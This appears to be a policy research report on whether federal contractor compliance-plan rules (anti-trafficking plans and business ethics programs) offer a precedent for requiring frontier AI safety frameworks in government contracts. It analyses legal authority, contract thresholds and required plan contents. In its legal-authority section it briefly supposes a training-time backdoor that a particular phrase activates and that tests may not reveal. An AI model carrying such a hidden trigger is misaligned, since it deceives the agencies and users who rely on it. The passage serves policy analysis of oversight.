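# Federal contractor compliance-plan mandates as a precedent for required AI safety frameworks

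## Compliance plans in federal contracts and safety frameworks at AI companies

The United States government awards more than $760 billion in contracts each year (Schoemaker, 2024, *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*), and it uses some of them to govern how its suppliers behave as well as what they deliver. Some contracts require a compliance plan, which is a written program to prevent, detect and correct specified kinds of misconduct. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for purchases by executive agencies, contains two such requirements. Contractors with enough work overseas must keep a plan against human trafficking, and contractors on many large contracts must keep a business ethics program aimed at fraud and bribery.

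The leading AI developers write frontier safety frameworks, which are related to the compliance plans that federal contractors write. The frameworks describe how the developers will test their most capable models for severe risks and what they will do about the risks they find. If the federal government made such a framework a condition of sale for AI vendors, what should it expect, based on its experience with the plans it already requires of other contractors?

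Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to engage with the government before they deploy frontier models (Mintz, *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition*, 2026). The order disclaims any licensing mandate, but Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that the government can impose one anyway through its purchasing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had already urged the administration to deny contracts to companies whose models fail a security review, Reuters reported in the Miami Herald. In October, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report on their security practices and certify at least every 90 days that the information remained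 accurate and complete (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). The bill's guidance on what companies should do would be voluntary.

### How a federal purchase works

A purchase starts with a solicitation, in which an agency publishes what it wants and its terms, and companies send in offers. At award, the agency accepts an offer and signs a contract. During performance, the contractor does the work and bills for it, often for years. At closeout, the agency settles the final payment and the records.

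Federal contractors can have compliance duties before award, during the work, and after final payment. A bidder for covered overseas work must certify before award that it has a plan to prevent human trafficking, and again every year after award. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2021) gives a contractor 30 days after award to produce a written code of business ethics and conduct, unless the agency allows longer. The contractor's duty to report fraud continues until at least three years after final payment.

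Contracting officers, the officials with authority to sign, administer and end federal contracts, specialize in buying. They handle the paperwork for anti-trafficking plans, ethics codes and cybersecurity controls, and would presumably handle it for AI safety frameworks too. Schoemaker lists training this workforce among the persistent difficulties in enforcing cybersecurity rules.

The agency's Inspector General (IG), an independent auditor and investigator, handles investigations. Contractors report suspected crimes and trafficking allegations to both the IG and the contracting officer. A contracting officer who receives credible information about a trafficking violation must promptly notify the IG and the agency official in charge of suspension and debarment, according to a reprint of the FAR's trafficking rules by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher. Suspension temporarily excludes a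 company from new federal awards, and debarment excludes it for a longer fixed period.

Companies take on most of these duties by signing a contract. The FAR's policy chapters are mainly instructions for the government's own buyers, and the text that binds companies is in Part 52. National Law Review's *The Government Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2026) explains that the ethics policy is in Subpart 3.10 and that the clause in Part 52 makes it a contractual obligation. A third text, the prescription, specifies when contracting officers are to insert the clause.

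The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) distinguishes a solicitation provision, which binds bidders before award, from a contract clause, which binds the contractor afterward. Its human trafficking rules use both. Contracting officers must include a certification provision in a solicitation if work worth at least $700,000 may be performed outside the United States, unless the purchase is entirely for commercially available off-the-shelf (COTS) items. A commercial product or service is, roughly, of a kind sold to the general public. A COTS item is a commercial product that is sold to the public in substantial quantities and that the government buys unmodified. The FAR applies fewer clauses to commercial purchases, and fewer still to COTS items. These exemptions matter a good deal to any rule for AI developers, because they sell much the same models to the government as to everyone else.

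A certification is a signed statement to the government that the company meets a requirement. A false certification can create liability under the False Claims Act, a civil statute under which anyone who knowingly submits false claims to the government can owe up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Many clauses also contain a flow-down, which requires the prime contractor to put the same terms into its subcontracts. The government has no direct contract with subcontractors, so it relies on flow-downs to reach companies further along the supply chain.

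A new contract clause normally goes through public notice and comment before it is added to the acquisition rules. Agencies can move faster with a class deviation, an approved departure from those rules for a whole group of contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, used a class deviation for its clause on large language models. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on October 19, with formal rulemaking still to follow.

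The council that maintains the FAR is also rewriting it. According to Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), the council proposed rewrites of 20 parts in June 2026 and another 16 in September, with the rest due by the end of the year. The overhaul is meant to remove text that is neither required by statute nor needed for sound purchasing. A compliance-plan mandate that rests only on regulation is therefore less secure than one that Congress has enacted.

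### The two existing plans

The anti-trafficking plan is meant to protect workers. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Combating Trafficking in Persons* (2025) bars contractors and their agents from using forced labor and from practices that trap workers in it, such as charging them recruitment fees, holding their passports, and misleading them about wages or housing. Where covered overseas work exceeds $700,000, the contractor must write a plan for preventing this conduct, including in its recruitment and any housing it provides. The plan must suit the size and complexity of the contract, the number of non-US citizens the company expects to employ, and how susceptible the work is to trafficking. The contractor must post the relevant contents for workers at the workplace and on its website where practicable. The contracting officer gets a copy only on request, and nobody is required to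 request one, according to *Human Trafficking* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

The business ethics program mainly protects the government from fraud, bribery, conflicts of interest, illegal gratuities and false claims by its suppliers. It requires a written code of conduct, and many contractors must also build an internal control system, meaning the procedures, reviews, reporting channels and discipline a company uses to check its own conduct. Contractors do not have to submit the code or the system for approval, but they must disclose in writing to the Inspector General any credible evidence of the listed violations by their own people or subcontractors. The program also matters outside the contract. According to National Law Review, the Justice Department and the federal sentencing guidelines use the same components to assess a company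 in trouble, and the overlap is deliberate.

Anti-trafficking compliance plans and contractor ethics programs differ in ways that matter for AI. An anti-trafficking plan is a document about one contract, while an ethics program is closer to a permanent department. They also protect different people. When a contractor overbills, the agency loses money and has its own reasons to investigate. When a recruiter two subcontracts down charges a worker an illegal fee, the worker has no dealings with the contracting officer, and the agency may still receive exactly what it ordered. An AI safety framework resembles the anti-trafficking plan in this respect, because the people at risk from a dangerous model are mostly members of the public, and the agency's copy of the software may work well.

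### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's written policy for identifying, testing for and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. For example, under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three areas of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. Before deploying a model that reaches High, OpenAI commits to having safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches Critical, it also commits to safeguards during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

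An AI developer chooses the risks its safety framework covers, sets the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and judges the results. It can also rewrite the framework. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), charges that within two years all three of the top developers retreated from their safety promises or found ways past them, and that no outside rule prevented it. ARI is campaigning for binding federal standards, so this is a critic's claim. But its broader point, that a promise binds a company only weakly if the company can amend it at will, doesn't depend on that claim.

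Some governments have started to require AI safety frameworks by law. California requires the largest developers to publish one, New York has passed a similar law, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to writing one. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of frontier models, which Mintz describes as the first such state requirement.

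No general federal contract rule appears to do the same. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists government data, supply chains, intellectual property and notice of model changes as the subjects of the GSA clause. The Pentagon's recent contract language allows officials to ask vendors about safeguards and evaluations, but the purpose is to assess truthfulness and ideological neutrality, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The White House has an accord with six companies that includes outside auditors, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives its first deadlines. The accord is not a term of any contract.

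Congress might require safety frameworks through ordinary legislation before federal contracts do. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require risk-management frameworks from developers whether or not they sell to the government, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that, as of December 1, one of the bill's two lead authors was reworking the text and might go ahead without the other.

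### What makes a precedent informative

Predicting how a safety-framework rule would work requires a precedent with a similar duty, similar parties and a record of results. Some resemblance is not enough, since almost any federal mandate resembles such a rule in some way. Schoemaker makes a case for cybersecurity, where the government also faced risks from a new technology and responded by putting standards into its contracts. Those similarities are a sensible reason to look at cybersecurity, but they are not enough to predict how a new rule would work.

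Writing a plan, following it, certifying compliance and reporting failures are much the same tasks for trafficking as for AI, and companies can neglect them in some of the same ways. The two differ more in what the plan is supposed to prevent. The anti-trafficking clause lists forbidden acts, and the ethics clause refers to existing federal crimes, so an auditor can compare a company's conduct with a fixed standard. AI developers have no agreed equivalent. They use the frameworks themselves to try to settle how much help with a pathogen is too much and which test would detect it. A contract clause that merely required a framework would leave those decisions to the vendor.

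Trafficking plans also differ in scope. Each covers one contract, whereas the risks from a frontier model come from the developer's whole operation, including models it has not yet sold. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends reviewing developers instead of individual models, since a system's capabilities depend on the underlying model, the software around it, and the computing power behind it. If that is right, the company-wide ethics program is the better template, even though the harm looks more like trafficking.

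The Pentagon's revised plan for checking cybersecurity would require audits of roughly 78,000 suppliers, according to Schoemaker, and much of the trouble with that program has been cost and volume. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a government that could never read 78,000 security plans could still read every safety framework if it employed people able to judge them.

Bargaining power may differ too. A construction firm that depends on government work will accept most clauses that come with it. Frontier developers have other customers, and Vincent reports that the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four of them were worth up to $200 million each. Vincent also reports that the department and Anthropic fell out in early 2026 over the limits Anthropic places on military use of its models, and that the department signed agreements with eight other companies in May. That dispute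 concerned a different subject, but it shows that contract conditions don't bind a developer that isn't selling to the government. Conditions can also affect work outside government contracts. Schoemaker notes that companies often extend the practices they adopt for federal work to their commercial business. With AI, that could happen almost automatically, because one model may serve both markets.

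Federal contracting rules on cybersecurity and human trafficking are a precedent for required AI safety frameworks, not just an analogy, because they have a record of results. The Defense Department at first let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity compliance, until a 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were not meeting many of the required controls, including some basic ones. GAO's review of compliance with the trafficking rules found missing certifications and incomplete plans in a small sample of contracts.

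These records mostly show whether the paperwork exists and whether controls are in place. GAO could count the missing certifications in its 12 contract files, but it could not tell from those files how many workers the plans had protected. Auditors would find it even harder to judge whether AI safety frameworks work, because the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare, and a year without one is weak evidence that a framework is working.

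## Legal authority for the mandate and the contracts it covers

A rule requiring AI vendors to keep a safety framework would need legal authority, and the source of that authority would affect how much of a vendor's business the rule could cover and how easily a later president could withdraw it. Congress and the president both ordered the anti-trafficking plan. The agencies that write the FAR created the business ethics program on their own, and Congress later acted to close a gap in it.

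### Where the existing mandates come from

The anti-trafficking rule goes back to the Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000, which defined severe forms of trafficking, including forced labor and debt bondage. Later amendments required agencies to include contract terms that let them end a contract if the contractor engaged in trafficking. The Defense Department, GSA and NASA, which jointly issue the FAR, implemented this requirement through an interim rule in April 2006. The interim rule created the FAR's trafficking subpart and its contract clause (Federal Register, 2007). At first, the clause did not apply to commercial services.

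By the final rule, the agencies had extended the clause to commercial purchases. Two laws from the 1990s limit which procurement statutes apply to such purchases, but the agencies pointed out in the Federal Register (2009) that the limit does not cover statutes with criminal or civil penalties. If Congress required AI safety frameworks in a law that carried no penalties and did not override the limit, commercial purchases would be exempt unless the council that maintains the FAR made a written finding to include them.

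President Obama introduced the compliance plan requirement in Executive Order 13627, signed in September 2012. By then, the Commission on Wartime Contracting, several Inspectors General and witnesses at congressional hearings had identified trafficking problems in government contracting. Congress followed in January 2013 with Title XVII of the annual defense authorization act. The order and the statute both required a compliance plan and annual certifications for contracts with more than $500,000 of work abroad. The agencies proposed a rule in September 2013, took comments from 20 respondents, and published the final version in the Federal Register in January 2015 as *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Ending Trafficking in Persons* (2015). It took effect that March, almost two and a half years after the president's order.

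Title XVII did not mention commercial purchases, so the FAR Council found in writing that exempting them was not in the government's interest. The executive order exempted COTS items from the plan and the certification. Title XVII also made the mandate harder to undo, because only Congress can repeal a statute. A president can revoke an executive order without Congress, as President Trump did in January 2025 with the affirmative action order that had bound contractors since 1965. Congress has since strengthened the trafficking rules with a 2022 law, cited in a proposed rule in the Federal Register, that requires agency heads to refer substantiated violations to the official in charge of suspension and debarment.

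Executive agencies issued the contractor ethics rule in November 2007 under their general authority to write purchasing rules; no statute required it. The Defense Department already recommended that its contractors adopt ethics programs, but the agencies concluded that a recommendation was too weak. Their evidence, in the final rule notice (Federal Register, 2007), included a report from the Army's suspension and debarment official that most of the small businesses he encountered in misconduct reviews had no compliance program. This is weak evidence that programs prevent misconduct, because it is one official's account and covers only companies already under review.

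Some commenters objected that a written code does not make a company follow it. The agencies replied that no law or regulation ensures compliance either, and that a code at least provides a standard for judging conduct. They also observed that most companies already had some kind of ethics code. Most leading AI developers likewise already have safety frameworks, so merely requiring one would change little for them. A rule would have to add something the voluntary documents lack, such as required contents or a penalty for ignoring the framework.

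The mandatory parts of the 2007 rule did not apply to commercial purchases, and the agencies moved the question of whether contractors must report their own misconduct to a separate rulemaking. Their reporting proposal would also have excluded commercial contracts and work performed overseas. Congress responded in June 2008 with the Close the Contractor Fraud Loophole Act. It directed the agencies to require timely notice of criminal violations and overpayments on contracts worth more than $5 million and lasting more than 120 days, expressly including commercial and overseas contracts. The agencies' second ethics rule, in November 2008, implemented the act and extended the written code requirement to commercial contracts.

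As a result, a statute requires the ethics clause's disclosure duty, but only regulation requires the written code, training and internal control system. The agencies could remove those three requirements through rulemaking, without an act of Congress.

### What a president can require without Congress

A president who wanted to require AI safety frameworks in federal contracts without new legislation would probably rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act. It lets the president prescribe policies "that the President considers necessary to carry out" the act, whose stated purpose is to give the government an economical and efficient procurement system. Courts have disagreed for decades about how much that language permits.

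The most generous reading of this authority comes from *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1979. President Carter had announced voluntary wage and price standards to fight inflation, then denied contracts worth more than $5 million to companies that did not follow them. The court upheld the policy because it found a sufficiently close nexus, or connection, between the order and the goals of economy and efficiency in procurement. It reasoned that wage and price restraint would tend to lower what the government paid. The court also cautioned that it was not giving the president a blank check. The case closely parallels an AI mandate in one respect, since Carter turned a voluntary standard into a condition of doing business with the government.

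Executive Order 14042, which President Biden signed in September 2021, tested the limits of this reasoning. It directed agencies to add a contract clause requiring contractors to follow workplace guidance on COVID-19. The guidance required contractors to ensure that covered employees were vaccinated, including some who did no work on a federal contract but shared a workplace with people who did. The administration argued that vaccination would reduce absences and labor costs, making contractors' work for the government more efficient.

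Three appeals courts ruled against the mandate, in appeals over orders that had blocked it:

- In *Kentucky v. Biden*, the Sixth Circuit reasoned in January 2022 that the act concerns the efficiency of the government's purchasing system. In its view, the act did not allow the president to impose a medical requirement on contractors' employees because he thought it would make them more productive. The court upheld the block a year later.
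- The Eleventh Circuit, in *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), distinguished terms specific to a project, which the act contemplates, from a requirement that applied across contracts whatever the contractor supplied. It also narrowed a nationwide order to the parties in the case.
- In *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022), the Fifth Circuit worried about what else the government's theory would allow. On the same logic, it suggested, a president could order contractors' employees to lower their body mass index, because obesity also contributes to absenteeism.

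The Eleventh and Fifth Circuits also applied the major questions doctrine, under which an executive action of great economic or political significance needs clear authorization from Congress. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), finding the mandate closely enough connected to efficiency and declining to apply the doctrine to the president's management of federal contracts. Biden revoked the mandate in May 2023, the Ninth Circuit later vacated its decision because the dispute was moot, and the Supreme Court never settled the question.

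Later cases about a $15 minimum wage for contractors' employees did not settle the question either. The Tenth Circuit upheld the wage order in 2024, as did the Fifth Circuit in 2025, although the Fifth had rejected the vaccine mandate. The Ninth Circuit, which had upheld the vaccine mandate, ruled against the wage order. Some circuits could therefore uphold an AI mandate issued under the same act while others reject it.

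The current administration relied on the same act in March 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14398, which targets what it calls racially discriminatory diversity, equity and inclusion activities by federal contractors. Arnold & Porter's *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks, Litigation Possibilities Under DEI Executive Order* (2026) describes the scope of the Procurement Act as unsettled and says this could expose the order to challenge. A coalition of academic and contractor organizations sued on April 20 in *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump*, according to Blank Rome's *New Suit Seeks to Enjoin EO 14398* (2026).

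That lawsuit challenges a requirement that an AI mandate might well copy. Under the order, contractors must acknowledge that compliance with its clause is material for purposes of the False Claims Act, which makes it easier to sue them for false claims if they violate the clause. Greenberg Traurig's *FAR Council Issues Deviation Implementing EO 14398* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue this acknowledgment has too little to do with economical and efficient purchasing. The government has some reason for confidence, because the Fourth Circuit, which hears appeals from the Maryland court where the case was filed, vacated an injunction against earlier diversity orders in February, according to the National Law Review (2026).

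In *Maryland v. Hegseth*, a group of states is challenging the agencies' steps to implement the executive order, but not the order itself, on procedural grounds that include the failure to seek public comment, according to another National Law Review (2026) article. GSA is adding the new clause to its contracts by class deviation, the same shortcut it used for its clause on large language models. If the states' argument succeeds, agencies that want an AI safety clause quickly will have to weigh the speed of a deviation against the risk that a court will strike the clause down.

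### Whether a duty on all training is close enough to one contract

Agencies can ordinarily set terms for the model they are buying without relying on the Procurement Act. They can require test results for the version they receive, protection for their data and notice before the vendor changes the model. The legal problem arises when a rule also covers models that the government isn't buying, as a rule about safety frameworks probably would.

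The best argument for a wider rule is that the government buys the product of the training process. If training introduces a hidden flaw, such as a backdoor that a particular phrase activates, the agency's copy will contain it, and tests of the finished model may not reveal it. The FAR already lets agencies require suppliers of complex or critical items to follow a recognized quality-management standard, because inspecting the delivered item is not enough. Similar reasoning could support a rule about how a developer trains and tests the family of models it sells to the government.

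The argument is weaker for harms to outsiders. If a stranger used a developer's public chatbot to help make a pathogen, the agency's own subscription would not become more expensive or less reliable. The government could point to the large cost of responding to an attack, but that theory has the same weakness that troubled the Fifth Circuit, since almost any improvement in public health or safety would save the government money somewhere. A duty covering every model a company develops also looks more like the across-the-board requirement the Eleventh Circuit described than a project-specific term.

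The existing anti-trafficking and ethics rules are a limited precedent because neither makes a contractor keep a plan for its purely commercial business, which is where most people encounter AI models. The anti-trafficking plan covers only the overseas portion of a contract. The ethics program operates across a company, but the control system in the Federal Acquisition Regulation is meant to discover improper conduct "in connection with Government contracts." The disclosure duty has the same limit.

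A president acting alone would have the strongest legal case for a rule limited to the training, security and testing of models that agencies buy. A rule covering all of a developer's models would be vulnerable to legal challenge, especially in the circuits that rejected the vaccine mandate. Congress could avoid the economy-and-efficiency question by enacting the requirement itself, as it did with Title XVII.

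A statute would still have to respect the Constitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution and sex trafficking. The Court accepted that the government can set conditions on how groups use its money, but held that it can't use those conditions to control their speech outside the funded program. Under this ruling, requiring developers to run tests and secure their models would be less of a problem than requiring them to publicly endorse the government's views about AI risk.

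### How the FAR overhaul treats the two clauses

The FAR overhaul that President Trump ordered in April 2025 (Executive Order 14275) makes the choice of legal authority more important. The FAR Council issued model class deviations, which nearly all agencies adopted, before it proposed formal rules. The Office of Management and Budget's announcement of the first proposed rules (OMB 2026) included a complaint that federal purchasing should not be judged by how well people handle paperwork. A new written-plan requirement would have to overcome that attitude.

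The ethics clause has survived so far. The September 2025 rewrite of FAR Part 3, which covers improper business practices, made mostly minor changes, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* (2025). The Commerce Department (2025) told its contracting officers that the fundamental rules of ethical conduct had not changed. The text on the government's *FAR Overhaul* site still has a subpart on the contractor code of business ethics. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) reports that the formal proposal of June 2026 would also keep the code-of-conduct requirements.

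The council has taken longer to reach the trafficking clause. Its first two sets of proposed rewrites left out Part 22, which contains the trafficking rules. The council can reword or move the clause, but Title XVII requires the compliance plan, so the council can't drop it.

As part of the overhaul, Executive Order 14275 also called for requirements without a statutory basis to end after five years. To carry this out, the FAR Council proposes to periodically ask the public whether to keep clauses that neither a statute nor an executive order requires, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). Each clause would stay in force until the council removed it through rulemaking. An AI safety clause based only on regulation would face this review. The parts of the ethics clause that go beyond the 2008 statute might too, although the proposal refers to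 whole clauses and Congress requires part of this one.

The administration has continued to add compliance duties, however. While the council was cutting the FAR, it issued the clause for the diversity order, which requires contractors to provide reports and access to their books and records. An administration that wanted safety frameworks could probably add them to the new FAR.

### Which contracts trigger the duties

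The trafficking clause applies much more broadly than the trafficking plan. FAR's *Solicitation provision and contract clause* requires contracting officers to put the clause in every solicitation and contract, so every contractor accepts the ban on forced labor, recruitment fees and the other prohibited practices.

The plan and its certification apply only to the portion of a contract that consists of services performed outside the United States, or supplies, other than COTS items, acquired there, and only if that portion's estimated value exceeds $700,000. FAR's *Certification Regarding Trafficking in Persons Compliance Plan* (2025) sets out what the apparent winner must certify.

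Under this test, a $50 million contract with $600,000 of work abroad does not require a plan. One commenter on the 2015 rule wanted to count the full value of any contract with some overseas work, and another wanted to cover all service contracts above $25,000. A third warned that contractors would split subcontracts to stay under the limit. The agencies answered in the Federal Register that the statute and the executive order had set the thresholds.

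The threshold has since risen with inflation, from $500,000 in the original rule to $550,000, and then to $700,000 in October 2025. The Federal Register (2025) notice of the latest increases covers dollar thresholds across the FAR. Periodic adjustment keeps the mandate from reaching contracts that are smaller in real terms as prices rise, but it doesn't reflect changes in how dangerous the work is.

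The ethics clause has a higher dollar threshold. It applies when a contract's expected value exceeds $7.5 million and the work will take 120 days or more. The dollar figure was $5 million in the 2008 statute and $6 million until October 2025. TE Connectivity, a manufacturer of electronic connectors, lists the new figure in its supplier terms. Fred Geldon of the law firm Steptoe and Johnson notes that the time requirement often excludes quick product deliveries.

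Once the clause applies, the contractor's size and the type of purchase determine how much of it the contractor must follow. Every covered contractor must have the written code, give it to employees working on the contract, exercise due diligence to prevent and detect criminal conduct, and disclose credible evidence of the listed violations. A contractor must also have the formal compliance program and the internal control system unless it represented itself as a small business for the award or the contract is for a commercial product or service.

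The agencies exempted small businesses from the training program and control system after commenters complained about the burden. The commercial exemption fits a long-standing policy of buying on terms close to those of the private market, so that companies with mostly private customers will sell to the government. An AI developer with billions of dollars in revenue can afford a compliance department, but it still gets the commercial exemption because the exemption depends on what the government is buying.

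Some of these duties flow down to subcontractors. The prime contractor must include the substance of the ethics clause in subcontracts that exceed the same dollar threshold and last more than 120 days. A subcontractor that discovers a violation reports it directly to the government rather than through the prime contractor. The prohibitions in the trafficking clause flow down to subcontracts of any value, but only subcontracts that meet the overseas test require a compliance plan and certification, before the subcontract award and every year afterward.

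Flow-down depends on the prime contractor to include the clause. If the prime leaves it out, the subcontractor has not agreed to it. This problem often arises with frontier AI, because agencies can buy a developer's models through software resellers and cloud companies instead of from the developer.

### A $40 million order for a frontier model

Suppose an agency orders a year of access to a frontier model for $40 million from a reseller, which is the prime contractor. The reseller keeps $2 million and pays the developer $38 million. The agency treats the purchase as a commercial service because the developer sells much the same access to private companies. Everyone working on the order is in the United States.

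| Duty | Reseller | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Trafficking prohibitions | Yes | Yes, through flow-down |
| Trafficking plan and certification | No | No |
| Written code of ethics | Yes | Yes, through flow-down |
| Disclosure of fraud, bribery and similar violations | Yes | Yes, through flow-down |
| Ethics compliance program and internal control system | No | No |
| Frontier safety framework | No | No |

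The trafficking plan is not required because the order involves no work abroad. The COTS exemption is irrelevant because COTS items do not include services. If the agency instead bought a copy of the model to run on its own computers, the vendor might be able to argue that the copy was an unmodified off-the-shelf product, but the exemption would matter only if the agency acquired the copy abroad.

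The ethics clause applies to both companies because the order and the subcontract are each worth more than $7.5 million and last a year. The clause counts any supplier or vendor that furnishes services to a prime contractor as a subcontractor, so a developer would have trouble arguing that it is only a supplier and therefore not covered. Because this is a commercial purchase, neither company has to set up the compliance program or the control system. If the reseller took the order under a contract that many agencies share, such as GSA's supply schedule, it would have to report a violation to the Inspectors General of both the ordering agency and the agency responsible for the shared contract.

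Neither clause requires a plan for the risks of the model itself. The developer must report credible evidence that an employee bribed a contracting officer, but neither clause requires it to report that its model helped a tester design a dangerous virus. The reseller could provide even less information about these risks, because it does not train the model and may know little about how the developer tests it.

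Small changes in the facts can remove even the duties that do apply. If the reseller bought access in ten separate $3.8 million subcontracts, none would exceed the threshold for flowing down the ethics clause. If the developer charged almost nothing, the clause would not apply to the order. This is realistic, since GSA announced deals in August 2025 under which OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to agencies for $1. A dollar threshold makes some sense for fraud, because the government's potential loss depends partly on how much it pays, but a model's capabilities do not depend on its price.

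If the developer built a model to the Defense Department's specifications and did not offer it to other customers, the model might not qualify as a commercial product. Without that status, the developer would need the full ethics program and control system unless it was a small business. Work abroad could require an anti-trafficking plan, but only if the work was part of the agency's order. If the developer hired workers in another country to label training data for all its models, it could argue that the labeling was general research and development and not part of the contract.

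A rule that copied the coverage of the two existing clauses would therefore not cover the way agencies ordinarily buy frontier AI. To reach the developer, it would have to apply to commercial services and flow down through resellers, whatever the price. The trafficking clause already does both for its basic prohibitions. The rule would also need a trigger based on the model, such as its capabilities or the computing power used to train it, because neither contract price nor place of work is a good guide to how dangerous a model is.

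## The minimum contents of a required plan

A rule covering frontier developers would still have to specify what their safety frameworks must contain, or a one-page statement of good intentions would satisfy it. The anti-trafficking clause lists procedures against particular abuses, while the ethics clause requires a company to build a system for managing its own conduct.

### The five elements of an anti-trafficking plan

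Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.222-50 Combating Trafficking in Persons* (2025), a compliance plan must include at least:

- an awareness program that tells employees which activities the government prohibits and how the company will punish violations;
- a process for employees to report violations without fear of retaliation, along with the phone number and email address of the Global Human Trafficking Hotline;
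- a recruitment and wage plan that allows only recruitment companies with trained employees, bans recruitment fees, and ensures that wages meet the host country's legal requirements or explains any difference;
- a housing plan, if the contractor or a subcontractor intends to provide or arrange housing, that ensures the housing meets the host country's housing and safety standards;
- procedures to prevent trafficking by agents and subcontractors, to monitor them and detect violations, and to terminate those who commit them.

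The last element covers subcontractors at any tier and any dollar value, including those that need no plan of their own. For example, the prime contractor's procedures must cover a catering subcontractor with $200,000 of overseas work.

The five elements don't match the clause's prohibitions exactly. No element is devoted to the rule against withholding workers' passports, or to the rule that contractors must usually pay for a foreign worker's trip home when the job ends. The awareness program must mention both rules and the subcontractor procedures must cover them, but a contractor could write a complete plan that barely deals with how its own managers handle passports.

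A short list of required contents makes a plan easy to write. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2019) published a checklist for companies that are about to promise the government a plan but don't have one. The checklist helps honest companies comply, but it would equally help a company that wanted a document for its bid and didn't intend to follow it.

### Fitting the plan to the contract

The five elements are a minimum, and the plan must also suit the contract's size, complexity and risk of trafficking.

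Suppose one contractor sends 20 American engineers to a base in Germany, and another brings 900 cooks and cleaners from several Asian countries to a base in the Persian Gulf. If both contracts exceed the threshold, both companies need an awareness program, a reporting process, a recruitment plan and subcontractor procedures. The first company's plan could be a few pages long. The second company would reasonably need to inspect dormitories, check on labor brokers in each country, and post notices in languages the workers can read. Contractors can tailor how much they do under each heading, but they can omit only the housing plan, which the first company doesn't need if its engineers rent their own apartments.

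The contractor first judges what is appropriate, and the clause contains no scoring system for checking that judgment. But an outsider can find the relevant facts fairly easily. For example, a contracting officer can learn how many foreign workers a company employs and where they sleep.

Lawmakers have adopted similar principles for AI. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), the state's law on frontier models, includes a statement of intent that developers' care should be proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks. The European Union's more detailed *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows a developer to do less for a model that is about as safe as one it has already assessed. To qualify, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model must score no higher on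 relevant benchmarks, and there must be no known difference that would materially raise the risk.

A federal rule could use the same approach to avoid requiring a full assessment for every minor update. But compliance would be harder to check than under the trafficking rule, because most of the facts that determine whether a framework is appropriate come from the developer's own tests.

### The ethics program and its deadlines

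The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.203-13 Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2021) requires a contractor to have a written code within 30 days after award and make a copy available to each employee working on the contract. The clause does not list topics the code must cover. Within 90 days after award, contractors without the small-business or commercial exemption must also set up an ethics awareness and compliance program and an internal control system. The contracting officer can extend both deadlines.

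The program consists mainly of training, which the contractor must give to its employees and its principals, meaning owners, directors, officers and senior managers. Agents and subcontractors receive training where appropriate. The internal control system must provide for at least the following:

- responsibility at a sufficiently high level, with adequate resources;
- reasonable efforts to keep out of senior positions anyone whom due diligence would have exposed as having violated the code;
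- periodic reviews of the company's practices and controls, including auditing to detect crime, evaluating whether the program works, and assessing the risk of criminal conduct;
- an internal reporting channel, such as a hotline, that allows anonymity or confidentiality, with instructions that encourage employees to use it;
- discipline for improper conduct and for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent or detect it;
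- timely written disclosure of certain violations to the Inspector General;
- full cooperation with government audits, investigations and corrective actions.

The periodic review makes this a system. If the company finds a problem in its risk assessment, such as a sales office where bribery is likely, it must take appropriate steps to change its program or controls. The anti-trafficking clause requires the contractor to keep its plan suited to the contract, but does not expressly require it to schedule reviews or evaluate whether the plan works.

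The 90-day period suits a company that is building a compliance department and will perform the contract for years. It would work poorly for an AI purchase, because the agency could be using the model on the first day. The anti-trafficking rules fit better because the company must certify that it has a plan before award and post the relevant contents by the time work begins. The EU code similarly requires signatories to finish their frameworks at least two weeks before they put a model on the market.

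### Where the ethics list came from

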